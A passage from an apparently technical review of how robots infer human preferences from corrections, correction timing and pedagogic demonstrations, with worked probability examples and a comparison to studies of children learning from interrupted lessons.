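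Judging the pushes together matters when the first one earns less than doing nothing. Suppose the owner cares about the shape three times as much as about progress, with weights (1, 3). Her first push earns 1 − 3 = −2, while leaving the arms alone would have earned 0. If the robot judges each push separately, the first looks like a mistake, as improbable as the second push was under "squeezed", and the robot cannot tell which of the two wishes she has. If it judges them as a pair, they earn −2 + 2 = 0. No other pair would have earned more, so the odds return to 7.4 to 1 in favour of her actual wish.

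"Squeezed" is also a rather easy rival, since hardly anyone wants squashed groceries. A more realistic alternative is an owner who cares only where the bag ends up, with weights (1, 0). The two pushes earn her 1 + 2 = 3, which is the most she could get, so the formula ties her with the owner who wants the bag intact. That tie comes partly from the shortcut in the normaliser. An owner who did not care about the shape could just as well have pushed the same arm twice, so the fact that she switched arms is weak evidence that she does care. Adding up all nine combinations of pushing the right arm, the left arm or neither, twice over, gives odds of about 1.7 to 1 for "intact". The shortcut loses this evidence because it looks only at the best score and ignores how many sequences reach it. (Against "squeezed" it does little harm, since the full sum gives 6.5 to 1 instead of 7.4.)

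The effort term also helps distinguish the owner who wants the bag intact from one who has no preference at all. With weights (0, 0) and no effort penalty, every sequence scores 0 out of a possible 0, so the formula treats the indifferent owner's pushes as no worse than any other choice. If each push subtracts 0.5, her two pushes lose 1 point and gain her nothing. The owner who wants the bag intact also loses 1 point, but she needed those pushes to get what she wants, so the odds move to 2.7 to 1 in favour of that explanation.

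### Fifteen people online and nine with real arms

Li and colleagues recorded people's corrections and checked how often each rule identified the reward the person was supposed to convey. In the first study, 15 participants used arrow keys in a web browser to redirect simulated robots that were heading for the wrong goal. Sometimes there was only one robot, and sometimes there were two that also had to keep a constant distance from each other. When there were two, the participant could correct only one at a time.

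The sequence rule did best in both versions, but with one robot the final-path rule was about as accurate, because people could correct nearly everything and the finished path showed what they wanted. The final-path rule's accuracy dropped significantly with two robots. For a simple task, the advantage of the sequence rule is mostly that the robot can learn before the person has finished.

The second study used two real robot arms and a bag of groceries. Nine participants each corrected the arms in five episodes. The robot chose among three candidate rewards, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

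| Rule | Accuracy | Episodes out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82% | 37 |
| Final path only | 53% | 24 |
| Each push independent | 31% | 14 |

The independent rule did no better than guessing, and extra feedback did not help it. In some episodes it gave the right reward a high probability at first, then a low one as more pushes arrived. Li and colleagues' explanation is the same as in the worked example. Participants could not redirect the arms without briefly squeezing or stretching the bag, and a robot that interpreted each such push on its own inferred that the bag's shape was unimportant.

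The gap between 82% and 31% is large, even for nine people, but the conditions favoured the sequence rule. The researchers told participants which features mattered most, showed them a path that followed the preferred reward, and asked them to correct the robot as well as they could with as little physical effort as possible. This last instruction is close to a description of D. The study therefore shows that the rule can recover what people want when they have been asked to behave roughly as it assumes. An owner in her kitchen has had no such instructions, so she may fix the direction first and only then realise that she cares about the bag, or she may care about it and forget the second push.

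It is also unclear which part of the method produced the gap. Li and colleagues give the independent rule only up to a constant of proportionality, and in the worked example a rule that treats each push separately gives the right or wrong answer depending on that constant. A test in which both rules measured people against the best they could have done would show how much linking the pushes adds.

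For unfinished feedback, the model's most important limitation is that K counts only the pushes so far, with no estimate of how many are still to come. Suppose the owner pushes the right arm and then the telephone rings. K stays at 1, and the robot stays undecided about the bag however long she is away. This keeps it from reading too much into her absence, but it also means the robot can't use silence as evidence. To do that, it would have to multiply each likelihood by the chance that someone with that wish would stop after K pushes. An owner who wants the bag intact would hardly ever stop while it was still squeezed, so the robot would treat a long silence as strong evidence for "squeezed", which would be a mistake here because the telephone interrupted her.

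More pushes do not always supply the missing information. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) describe a person who wants a robot to move something across a table but cannot reach the other side. All her demonstrations stop partway, so a robot that averages them will stop short too, however many she gives. They suggest that the robot could also ask her to compare two complete paths, since she can recognise a good one even if she can't produce it. In their simulations with 500 artificial users, a robot that received ten such comparisons after one demonstration had lower regret than a robot that received only the demonstration. Those users had no trouble reaching, however, so using comparisons to make up for limited reach is still a proposal.

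*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) relies less on the content of a correction. It uses people's corrections to work out which coordinated joint movements are worth exploring. The robot then tries adjustments within that range and keeps those that earn the most reward on the task. A push that went only halfway would not teach the robot to go only halfway. But the robot needs a measure of success that it can check for itself, and no such measure exists for how much squeezing an owner will tolerate.

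### What the moment of a push reveals

The accumulated evidence is based on scores for paths and forces. It doesn't directly include how long the owner watched before she stepped in, which may also indicate what she wants. A group at Yale has studied this with a robot arm that puts coloured blocks into matching holes while a person watches and corrects it.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised 64 attempts by a robot arm. Half of them supervised a good robot, whose plan would have succeeded 75% of the time, and half a poor one, whose plan would have succeeded 25%. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it followed fixed plans. When the arm moved in the usual efficient way, people corrected the good robot after 13.5 seconds on average and the poor one after 14.3.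 They also missed 2.8% of the good robot's failures and 11.3% of the poor one's, and unnecessarily corrected 9.8% of the good robot's successful attempts and 2.0% of the poor one's. The researchers had expected people to trust the good robot and wait longer to correct it. They suggest that people instead hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

Another figure in the same study casts doubt on this. Wang and colleagues report that failures made up 4.1% of the attempts that people left uncorrected with the poor robot, and 7.1% with the good one. But the poor robot was going to fail in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, they left about 5 failures and 16 successes uncorrected, so failures would make up about 26% of the uncorrected attempts. The same calculation for the good robot gives 1%. Switching the two robots' labels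 throughout gives numbers close to the reported ones, and would mean that people behaved as the researchers first predicted. The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain, perhaps for the timing as well. Either way, a robot's track record seems to affect both when people step in and what it means when they don't, so a model that leaves it out will misinterpret both.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* uses 3,585 corrections from 120 people in the same set-up. Its reasoning is Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities for the possible goals:

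P(goal | moment of the push) ∝ P(moment of the push | goal)

A path to the right would have looked wrong early on if the block belonged in a hole on the left, but fine until the last moment if the block belonged in a hole near the end of that path. An early push therefore makes the hole on the left more likely.

The right-hand side comes from the timing model described earlier, which uses seven features of the arm's motion. It predicted corrections better than a model based only on path efficiency. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved its predictions for all but the latest corrections, which suggests that people pay more attention to how the arm is moving than to how far it has left to go.

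They then estimated the goal in three ways: from the timing, from where the person took hold of the arm and which way it first moved, and from both. For corrections that began within the first 90% of the path, the combined estimate was the best. When they included corrections from the last 10%, the combined estimate was worse than the one from location and direction alone. Once the person had let go, the timing added nothing, because people usually released the arm very close to the right hole.

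So timing helps while a correction is still incomplete, which is when the robot with the grocery bag needs help. In that task, even the end of the first push does not reveal the goal, so timing might remain useful for longer. However, nobody in these studies had to correct two arms, and the researchers present this longer benefit as a possibility for more complex tasks.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026), working with Tesca Fitzgerald, turned each of 876 corrections from the same recordings into a series of comparisons. After the push, each point on the corrected path counts as better than the matching point on the path the robot had planned. Before the push, each moment counts as worse than the one before it, on the theory that people watch a robot's behaviour get worse until they have had enough. An alternative version let the behaviour improve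 up to a peak and then decline. As in coactive learning, the corrected path only has to be better than the planned one.

The comparisons from after the push were good for inferring the goal. The comparisons from before the push, in the version with a steady decline, were best for predicting how soon a correction would come. Their average error was about 0.9 seconds in the runs that Wang used to choose the settings, against 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for the comparisons from after the push. A model that used both did well on both tests, and it did about as well with people whose corrections it had never seen. It also did better than a version of the intervention model by Korkmaz and Bıyık. Most of the forecasts got worse when the researchers shuffled the order of the values leading up to a correction, so the decline itself helps predict the correction, as well as the level it reaches.

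These forecasts are of limited help with an unfinished correction, because the model had the true goal when it made them and was tested only on attempts that included a correction. It predicts how many seconds will pass before someone who is certain to push does so. The robot with the bag has to work out whether the owner will push again at all, without knowing what she wants. Participants at Yale could correct the arm more than once per attempt, so recordings of second pushes may already exist, but the researchers who studied the 3,585 corrections analysed only the first one in each attempt.

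## Demonstrations on a grid: literal and pedagogic readings compared

People can also teach a robot by doing a task themselves while it watches, and what they leave out may be deliberate. If a teacher's route doesn't cross a patch of purple tiles, purple may be dangerous, or the patch may just have been out of her way. A learner that knows she is teaching has more reason to think purple is dangerous.

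*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people act differently when they teach. Sixty people recruited online crossed a small grid to reach a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point.

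After the participants had practised, the researchers told them which colours were safe and split them into two groups. One group, the scorers, only collected points. The other group, the teachers, also collected points, but they knew that another person would watch their route, work out from it which colours were safe, and cross a different grid. The teachers would receive that person's points as a bonus. Everyone crossed the grid under each of the eight reward functions. The researchers excluded two people because of missing data.

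The scorers took efficient routes. The teachers made detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones would have done as well, and sometimes stepped back and forth between two safe colours. On average they returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the scorers. The two groups earned about the same number of points, because an extra step on a safe tile lost them no points. Teaching therefore required unusually little sacrifice in this task, and someone pushing a robot arm would have more reason to skip the detour.

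Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard learning program that assumes people are only pursuing the goal. The program recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the scorers'. A learning program can therefore benefit from teaching even if it isn't designed to account for it.

### Four roles and a ranking

Milli and Dragan used the same recordings to ask which assumption is safer for a robot. They took their formulas from a later model in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), which describes a route one step at a time. Let Q_r(s, a) be the total reward a person can expect if she takes step a from tile s and then continues as well as possible under the reward function r. The literal human chooses her steps by

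P_L(a | s, r) ∝ exp(Q_r(s, a) / τ_L)

This is the same noisily rational human model, with 1/τ_L in place of β. After each step, the literal robot updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, using P_L as its model of the human.

The pedagogic human's reward includes the teaching bonus mentioned earlier:

r′ = r + κ × (rise in the literal robot's belief in r)

P_P(a | s, r) ∝ exp(Q_r′(s, a) / τ_P)

Here κ sets how much she cares about teaching, and τ_P sets how noisy her choices are. The pedagogic robot updates its beliefs the same way the literal robot does, but with P_P in place of P_L.

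To compare the four possible pairs, Milli and Dragan write U(H, R) for a payoff that the human and the robot share, such as the chance that the robot identifies the right reward function. H₀ and R₀ are the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones. A robot is a best response to a human if no other robot would do better with her. A human's behaviour is an improving response to a robot if it does at least as well with that robot as her previous behaviour did. The proof takes three lines:

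1. R₁ is a best response to H₁, so U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
2. H₁ is an improving response to R₀, so U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
3. R₀ is a best response to H₀, so U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The ranking holds even if the human teaches badly, as long as her teaching does not make the literal robot do worse than if she had not tried to teach. It requires more of the robots, each of which must respond perfectly to the kind of human it expects.

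Milli and Dragan compare the two mismatched pairs, U(H₁, R₀) and U(H₀, R₁), and conclude that the literal robot is the more robust choice. But those pairs differ in the human as well as in the robot, and a designer can only choose the robot. For any given human, the proof says only that a robot with the right assumption does at least as well as a robot with the wrong one. If a share p of people teach, the pedagogic robot is the better choice when

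p × (its gain with people who teach) > (1 − p) × (its loss with people who do not)

The ranking does not give the size of the gain or the loss, so the choice depends on data.

### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan first simulated people who followed the formulas exactly. As expected, the pedagogic robot identified the reward function more often than the literal robot when the simulated people taught. With the routes of the real participants, the order from best to worst was:

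1. Literal robot, teachers
2. Pedagogic robot, teachers
3. Literal robot, scorers
4. Pedagogic robot, scorers

The difference between the literal and pedagogic robots that watched teachers was not significant, so the data do not show that the literal robot was better with them. But the pedagogic robot did not have the expected advantage, even though these people were trying to teach and its model was designed to describe them.

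One possible reason is that some of the teachers did not really teach. The literal model better described 89.7% of the scorers, while the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest just scored points, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

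They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two kinds of behaviour from step to step. An even mixture best fit the teachers as a whole, but individuals varied widely. Simulating everyone with the even mixture left the pedagogic robot at 97%, and simulating each person's own mixture brought it down to 90% again.

This explains only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more, but Milli and Dragan could not identify them. The settings may also have contributed. Ho and colleagues had chosen them in the 2018 study to produce human-like routes, and the robot might have done better with other values.

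### A better forecast and a worse inference

The obvious remedy is to give the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of teachers. Milli and Dragan gave it the step-by-step mixture, which predicted the teachers' routes far better than either pure model, but the robot became no better at identifying the reward function. They use a small example to show how this can happen. A person has wish A or wish B and does one of three things, x₁, x₂ or x₃. There are nine observations, and two models of how people behave:

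| Wish | Behaviour | Times observed | Chance under model 1 | Chance under model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A | x₂ | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | x₂ | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | x₃ | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the probability a model gives to the behaviour, given the wishes. It is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ for model 1 and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ for model 2, so it is four times as high for model 1.

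The inferential likelihood is the probability a model gives to the true wishes after it has seen the behaviour. Both models are certain about x₁, which only a person with wish A would do, and about x₃, which only a person with wish B would do. That leaves the three cases of x₂. Starting from even odds, model 1 gives each wish a probability of 1/2, so it scores (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives B a probability of 2/3. It is right about B twice and wrong once, so it scores (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. The worse predictor therefore infers the wishes better. (The paper prints a cube instead of the square, and so does Milli's thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022). The cube would give 0.099 and reverse the conclusion.)

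The example depends on both models starting from even odds, although B accounts for six of the nine observations. Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, but model 2's error happens to compensate for the wrong starting odds. If both models started with a probability of 2/3 for B, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. On the grid, the eight reward functions came up equally often, so even odds were correct and this explanation does not apply.

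A model can also predict demonstrations well but lead to bad inferences because of which steps it predicts well, and this could happen on the grid. Many steps, such as the last few to the goal, are about equally likely under every reward function. Predicting them well raises a model's score, but they cancel out in Bayes' rule, so the robot learns nothing about the colours from them. The inference depends on the few steps where a person could have touched purple and did not. A model can be wrong about those steps and still have the better overall score.

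### When the teacher stops early

The simplest example in Milli and Dragan's paper shows why an unfinished lesson can mislead a pedagogic robot more than a literal one. A person walks to a goal. Pavement is always allowed, and the robot wants to know whether grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes it half the time, while a pedagogic human always takes it to show that it is fine. If grass is not allowed, both stay on the pavement. The robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, then sees the person walk on the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 33%, and a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero.

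Suppose that real teachers are slightly less consistent and take the grass 95% of the time when it is allowed. A pedagogic robot that knows this puts the probability at 5%. Now suppose also that half of all teachers have to stop before they reach the grass. Someone who wanted to show that grass was fine would then be seen only on the pavement with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525

and the right answer is 0.525 / (0.525 + 1), or 34%. The literal robot's 33% is almost exactly right, though only by luck. It knows nothing about interruptions, but it expects people to pass up allowed options quite often, which has much the same effect. If only one teacher in ten had to stop early, the right answer would be 13%, and the pedagogic robot would be closer. Which robot is better therefore depends on how often people stop before they have shown everything they meant to show.

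The same problem arises with the cup and the laptop when the owner can fix only one thing per push. The literal robot put "lower only" at 65%. The pedagogic robot assumes the blend of reward and teaching used earlier, under which an owner who wants both changes would move the cup away first 71% of the time, because that push shows she cares about the laptop. Since she lowered it instead, the pedagogic robot puts "lower only" at 77%. If she always fixes the height first, the right answer is still 50%, so the pedagogic robot is further off than the literal one.

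*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) presents this stronger inference as an advantage. It proves that there is a limit on what a literal robot can learn from one action, however reliable the person is, and that a robot that expects teaching can exceed it. In the cup example, the limit is two thirds for the literal robot and four fifths for the pedagogic one. The stronger inference helps if the owner does choose her most informative push first.

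A pedagogic robot can wait before treating an omission as final. In the 2018 model the teacher plans ahead, so if she starts with orange while she can still reach purple, the robot should conclude little about purple. The omission matters much more once she reaches the goal without having touched purple. But the model doesn't allow for a second lesson, so the robot can't distinguish a teacher who means to show purple tomorrow from one who is avoiding it. Every recorded route ended at the goal, so these experiments did not test unfinished lessons. An easy first test would be to cut the routes short and run both robots on what remains.

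### The case for expecting to be taught

The argument for pedagogic robots starts from the idea that people have a reason to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The paper proves that behaving like an expert who ignores the robot is not always the human's best strategy.

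The example involves paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. When the two values sum to 1, as they do here, she should make one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. If she ignored the robot's turn, she would do so only at exactly 0.5.

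In this example, though, a literal robot would respond to each of her choices in the same way as a pedagogic one, so all the improvement comes from her teaching. This fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers should perhaps make robots easier to teach instead of making them infer more from what people do.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, give an example in which the robot's interpretation does matter. A person wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad, and she waits on her second turn. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a robot that expects to be taught concludes that she wants soup and finishes it. A literal robot fails after seeing the same actions. In games with four recipes, simulated teachers and a robot that expected teaching cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when both the human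 and the robot were literal. Because the comparison changed both the human and the robot, it does not show how much the robot's interpretation contributed.

Waiting is a risky signal in a real kitchen. If the person wants salad but stops to answer the door, the robot might take her absence as a request for soup and purée the tomatoes. The meaning of a pause also changes from game to game. In an example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), a person who wants a sandwich rather than soup does best to wait, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a game can have several equally consistent conventions, and a robot and a person using different ones will misunderstand each other.

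Malik and colleagues also tested mismatched pairs, with four recipes and simulated people. When the people made occasional mistakes and both robots allowed for this, the pairs prepared the right recipe this often:

| | Robot expects teaching | Robot does not expect teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 97% | 75% |
| Person does not teach | 41% | 48% |

These figures match Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the pedagogic robot is still the better choice if more than about a quarter of people teach, because it gains about 22 points with people who teach and loses about 7 with people who do not. The gain depends on which literal robot it is compared with. A literal robot that assumed people never made mistakes also reached 97% with the same error-prone teachers, and 38% with the people who did not teach. In these simulations, whether the person taught made much more difference than what the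 robot expected.

In a pilot study, Malik and colleagues had twelve people cook with two virtual robots and told them that one expected to be taught and the other would only observe. Across all tasks, the robot that expected teaching was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It was clearly better when there were five possible recipes, but each participant attempted that task only once with each robot. Ten of the twelve preferred the robot that expected teaching. Many also said they had behaved much the same with both, which suggests that people may teach even when they know the robot doesn't expect it.

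Human learners seem to lose less than robots when they wrongly assume that someone is teaching. In a 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed the recorded grid routes to new participants, one route each, and told some of them that the person was trying to show them which colours were safe. Seeing a teacher's route instead of a scorer's multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. Being told that the route was meant to teach multiplied them by 1.14, enough to raise 70% accuracy to about 73%. The researchers found no sign that this instruction helped less when the route came from a scorer. The instruction also made participants slightly more confident. People may be better than the robots at noticing when a route does not look like teaching, but the study did not test this.

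Later work with artificial teachers supports the pedagogic reading but avoids the hardest part of the problem. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained simulated robot arms to arrange blocks. Learning was faster when the teacher chose clear demonstrations and the learner practised recognising goals from its own movements, especially when there were few demonstrations. But after each demonstration the teacher told the learner whether it had guessed the goal correctly, so a wrong inference did not last. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) uses a more cautious rule for omissions. The learner decides that purple doesn't matter for any goal only after the tutor has passed over the purple balls, which are the most common, in five demonstrations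 in a row, so a single interruption would do no harm.

Language models also tend to fill gaps in a speaker's instructions from context, even when there is evidence that this is a mistake. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) compares a speaker whose incomplete instructions mean what the context suggests with a literal speaker for whom that reading is often wrong. With the first speaker, GPT, Claude and Gemini filled the gaps from context in 98%, 92.4% and 88.8% of cases, respectively. With the literal speaker, when earlier feedback suggested that the contextual reading was probably wrong, GPT still chose it 79% of the time and Gemini 70%, while Claude's rate stayed at 92.4%.

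## A toy lesson broken off: what children infer from what was not shown

The closest human evidence on lessons that stop halfway comes from preschool children in a science museum. For *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 children, aged four to six, a toy built from coloured pipes. The toy had four functions that were hard to spot. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak, a button hidden inside a blue tube lit up the tube's far end, a small pad played notes, and two black tubes held mirrors that reflected the child's face.

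The four groups differed in how the adult introduced the toy. She gave 25 children a complete lesson, in which she said she would show them how her toy worked, pulled the tube to make it squeak, announced "This is how my toy works!" and did it again. Another 20 had the same lesson, but immediately after the demonstration the adult said she had forgotten to write something down and had to do it right away. With the next 20, she pretended to have just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, and repeated the action in surprise. The last 20 saw the toy but no demonstration. In every group, she then invited the child to play and figure out how the toy worked, and left the child to play.

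| Average per child | Finished lesson | Interrupted lesson | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play time in seconds | 119.2 | 179.6 | 132.7 | 205.7 |
| Kinds of action tried | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Kinds of action in the first minute | 3.16 | 3.75 | 4.90 | 4.15 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

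Children who had the finished lesson tried less and found less, although the adult had encouraged every group equally to explore. The difference was significant on every measure when the researchers compared that group with all the others combined. But this comparison doesn't test the finished lesson against the interrupted one alone, or establish that the other groups behaved alike. On some measures the interrupted group fell between the finished-lesson and accident groups. Its share of play spent on the squeaker was exactly midway between theirs, and in the first minute it was closer to the finished-lesson group. However, it found more functions than any other group. With 20 children in each group, it is hard to say whether an interruption cancels the effect of a lesson or only weakens it.

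### What a finished lesson rules out

Bonawitz and colleagues explain the result by saying that the child reasons like a pedagogic robot, using the bare teaching formula from the cup example. She starts with what she would conclude if nobody were teaching her, uses that to predict what the teacher will do, and then revises her conclusion.

Suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to only squeak or to both squeak and light up. If the toy does both, the teacher can show the squeak, the light or both. A child who doesn't assume teaching would still find the two possibilities equally likely after only the squeak, but would be certain the toy does both after seeing the light. The formula therefore weights the teacher's three options 0.5, 1 and 1, so the teacher shows only the squeak one time in five. A child who assumes teaching and is shown only the squeak should put the probability of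 "squeaks only" at 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 83%. If the child uses this new conclusion to predict the teacher again, the probability rises to 93%, and a third round raises it to 97%.

Real teachers also forget things, so it is simpler to assume a rate. Say that a teacher with a second function to show leaves one out one time in ten, and then picks at random which one to show. She shows only the squeak with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and

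P(squeaks only | finished lesson) = 1 / (1 + 0.05), or about 95%

If something interrupts the lesson after one randomly chosen function, a teacher with two functions would have reached only the squeak half the time:

P(squeaks only | interrupted lesson) = 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%

An accident leaves the odds even, because the adult was equally likely to knock that tube whichever toy it was.

The 67% disagrees with Bonawitz and colleagues, who argue that an interrupted lesson is no evidence against further functions, because the starting assumptions differ. In the example, the child assumes the toy squeaks and wonders only about the light. A child who has never seen the toy doesn't know which parts do anything. Suppose she thinks one or two parts work, with even odds, and that each part is equally likely to work.

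| What she saw | Probability of "squeaks only" if she knew it squeaked | Probability if she did not know which parts work |
|---|---|---|
| Finished lesson | 95% | 91% |
| Interrupted lesson | 67% | 50% |
| Accident | 50% | 33% |

In the right-hand column, she learns nothing from the interrupted lesson about how many parts work, as the researchers say. The accident makes her expect more working parts, because a toy with two is twice as likely to respond to a random tug. In both columns, the interruption divides the odds on "squeaks only" by ten, from 20 to 1 down to 2 to 1 in one and from 10 to 1 down to even in the other. The factor of ten comes from the one-in-ten chance that a teacher would leave out a second function deliberately or carelessly. That low chance no longer counts against a second function when the interruption could explain why it wasn't shown.

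An earlier version of the work by Bonawitz and colleagues (2009) compared a fuller model with the play of 48 children. The model assumed that toys with many working parts are rare and allowed for the 17% of attempts in which a child performed the right action but got no effect. Its probabilities for the number of working parts correlated at 0.90 with the share of children who explored that number. The experiment's only conditions were a finished lesson, an accident and no demonstration, so the correlation supports the account of omission in general but does not test it for an interrupted lesson.

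### Who was teaching, and whom

The one-in-ten rate describes a particular teacher with a particular pupil in mind, and children seem to attend to both. In a second experiment with 64 preschoolers, Bonawitz and colleagues had some children watch from about two metres away while the adult taught someone else. Children who overheard a lesson to another child found 0.75 further functions on average, nearly as few as the 0.50 found by children taught directly. Those who overheard the same lesson given to their own parent found 1.31, and those who watched the adult squeak the toy for her own amusement found 1.00. A teacher leaves out what the pupil already knows or would not care about, so a lesson is a good guide to the toy only for someone with similar knowledge. The researchers could not rule out that the children also paid less attention to a parent than to an unfamiliar child, though both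 groups learned the squeak equally well.

A teacher's record matters too. Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014), in *Sins of omission*, found that six-year-olds explored a toy more broadly if the person demonstrating it had earlier left things out. According to MIT News' *The whole truth*, children first discovered everything a toy could do, then watched a teacher demonstrate all or only some of its functions. The teacher then showed them one function of a new toy that had four. In the worked example, the 95% would fall to 80% if the teacher omitted something half the time. Children also judge why a teacher left something out. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?* by Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon (2017), 34 preschoolers rated a teacher who omitted functions she didn't know about above one who omitted functions she knew, but rated both below a teacher who knew and showed everything.

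A teacher can also say that the lesson is incomplete. Audrey Kittredge, David Klahr and Anna Fisher tested this with children aged four to seven who were hunting for toy animals in a miniature forest, and reported the results in *Sensitivity to Subtleties in Children's Early Learning and Teaching* (2015), a session at a meeting of the American Educational Research Association. Children who saw one way to find an animal found fewer in other kinds of hiding place than children who saw no demonstration. Children who saw the demonstration and were also told that there "could be lots of other ways to find animals" found about as many as those who saw no demonstration. The hint's benefit is less certain than that suggests, because a direct comparison of demonstrations with and without it showed a marginal difference in one experiment and none in the other.

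### The interruption again, with toddlers and in Hungary

Two later studies repeated the interrupted lesson. In *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016) gave two-year-olds a felt pyramid they could manage, and an adult showed them its beeper. Children spent 66% of their play on the beeper after a finished lesson, 48% after an interrupted one and 47% after an accident, so the interruption looks the same as the accident here. Shneidman and colleagues compared the finished and interrupted lessons directly and found a significant difference (p = 0.015) with 20 children in each group. In a second experiment, both American toddlers and toddlers from Yucatec Mayan villages, where adults rarely give children explicit lessons, concentrated more on the beeper after a lesson than after watching an adult use it during a phone call. Experience of school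 therefore does not seem necessary for the effect.

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers with a new four-function toy. They rotated which function the adult showed, so the result could not depend on one function being especially entertaining. Two groups of 32 saw a demonstration. In one, the adult finished with "This is how this toy can be played with!" In the other, the adult broke off immediately after the demonstration to deal with something forgotten.

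Two more groups of 32 explored the toy until they discovered a function themselves. At that moment the adult took the toy away. In one group the adult said "Super!" and then the same sentence about how to play with it, and in the other the adult said only "Super." All four groups then played alone. Another 20 children played without any intervention.

| Average per child | Finished demonstration | Interrupted demonstration | Own discovery, with the sentence | Own discovery, "Super" only |
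|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action tried | 4.44 | 6.16 | 5.75 | 6.09 |
| Further functions found | 0.72 | 1.34 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Share of play on the first function | 52% | 29% | 53% | 43% |

Zsoldos and Király made two planned comparisons on each measure, so they lowered the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025 to correct for the extra chance of a false positive. The difference between the finished demonstration and the other three groups together met this threshold for kinds of action (p = 0.006) but not for further functions found (p = 0.044), although the original study had found that effect. Play time did not differ between groups and was about five minutes in each.

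This makes it a partial replication, but the evidence on functions is stronger than the failed comparison suggests. In an additional analysis that allowed for age, children found significantly fewer functions after the finished demonstration than after the interrupted one (p = 0.007). They also found fewer than children who played without any intervention, while the interrupted group did not differ from those children. Zsoldos and Király counted a function as found only if it worked, so a child who pressed the squeaker too gently got no credit, whereas Shneidman and colleagues had counted such attempts.

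The two demonstration groups differed in more than the interruption. Zsoldos and Király describe the interrupted adult's talk as unrelated to the toy, so children in that group apparently never heard the sentence about how to play with it. A child could take that sentence as an instruction, which may explain some of the gap between 4.44 and 6.16. The museum study controls for this better, because its interrupted lesson followed the same script as the finished one up to the excuse.

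The groups that made their own discovery help to separate the effect of the sentence from the effect of the omission. Children who heard the sentence after finding a function themselves spent as much of their play on that function as children who had watched a finished demonstration. Yet they tried nearly as many other things as children who heard only "Super", and did not differ significantly from those who played without intervention. The sentence marked the function as important without implying that there was nothing else to find. The inference from omission explains this, because an adult who picks one function out of four may have a reason for skipping the others, whereas an adult who approves of a child's chance discovery has not skipped anything.

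There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. In the demonstration and discovery groups combined, children who heard the sentence tried fewer kinds of action than those who did not (an average of 5.09 compared with 6.12), so the sentence itself may have limited their exploration. The researchers also replaced ten children in the discovery groups who would not explore or could not find a function, which left those groups with keener or more capable explorers.

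### From toys to wishes

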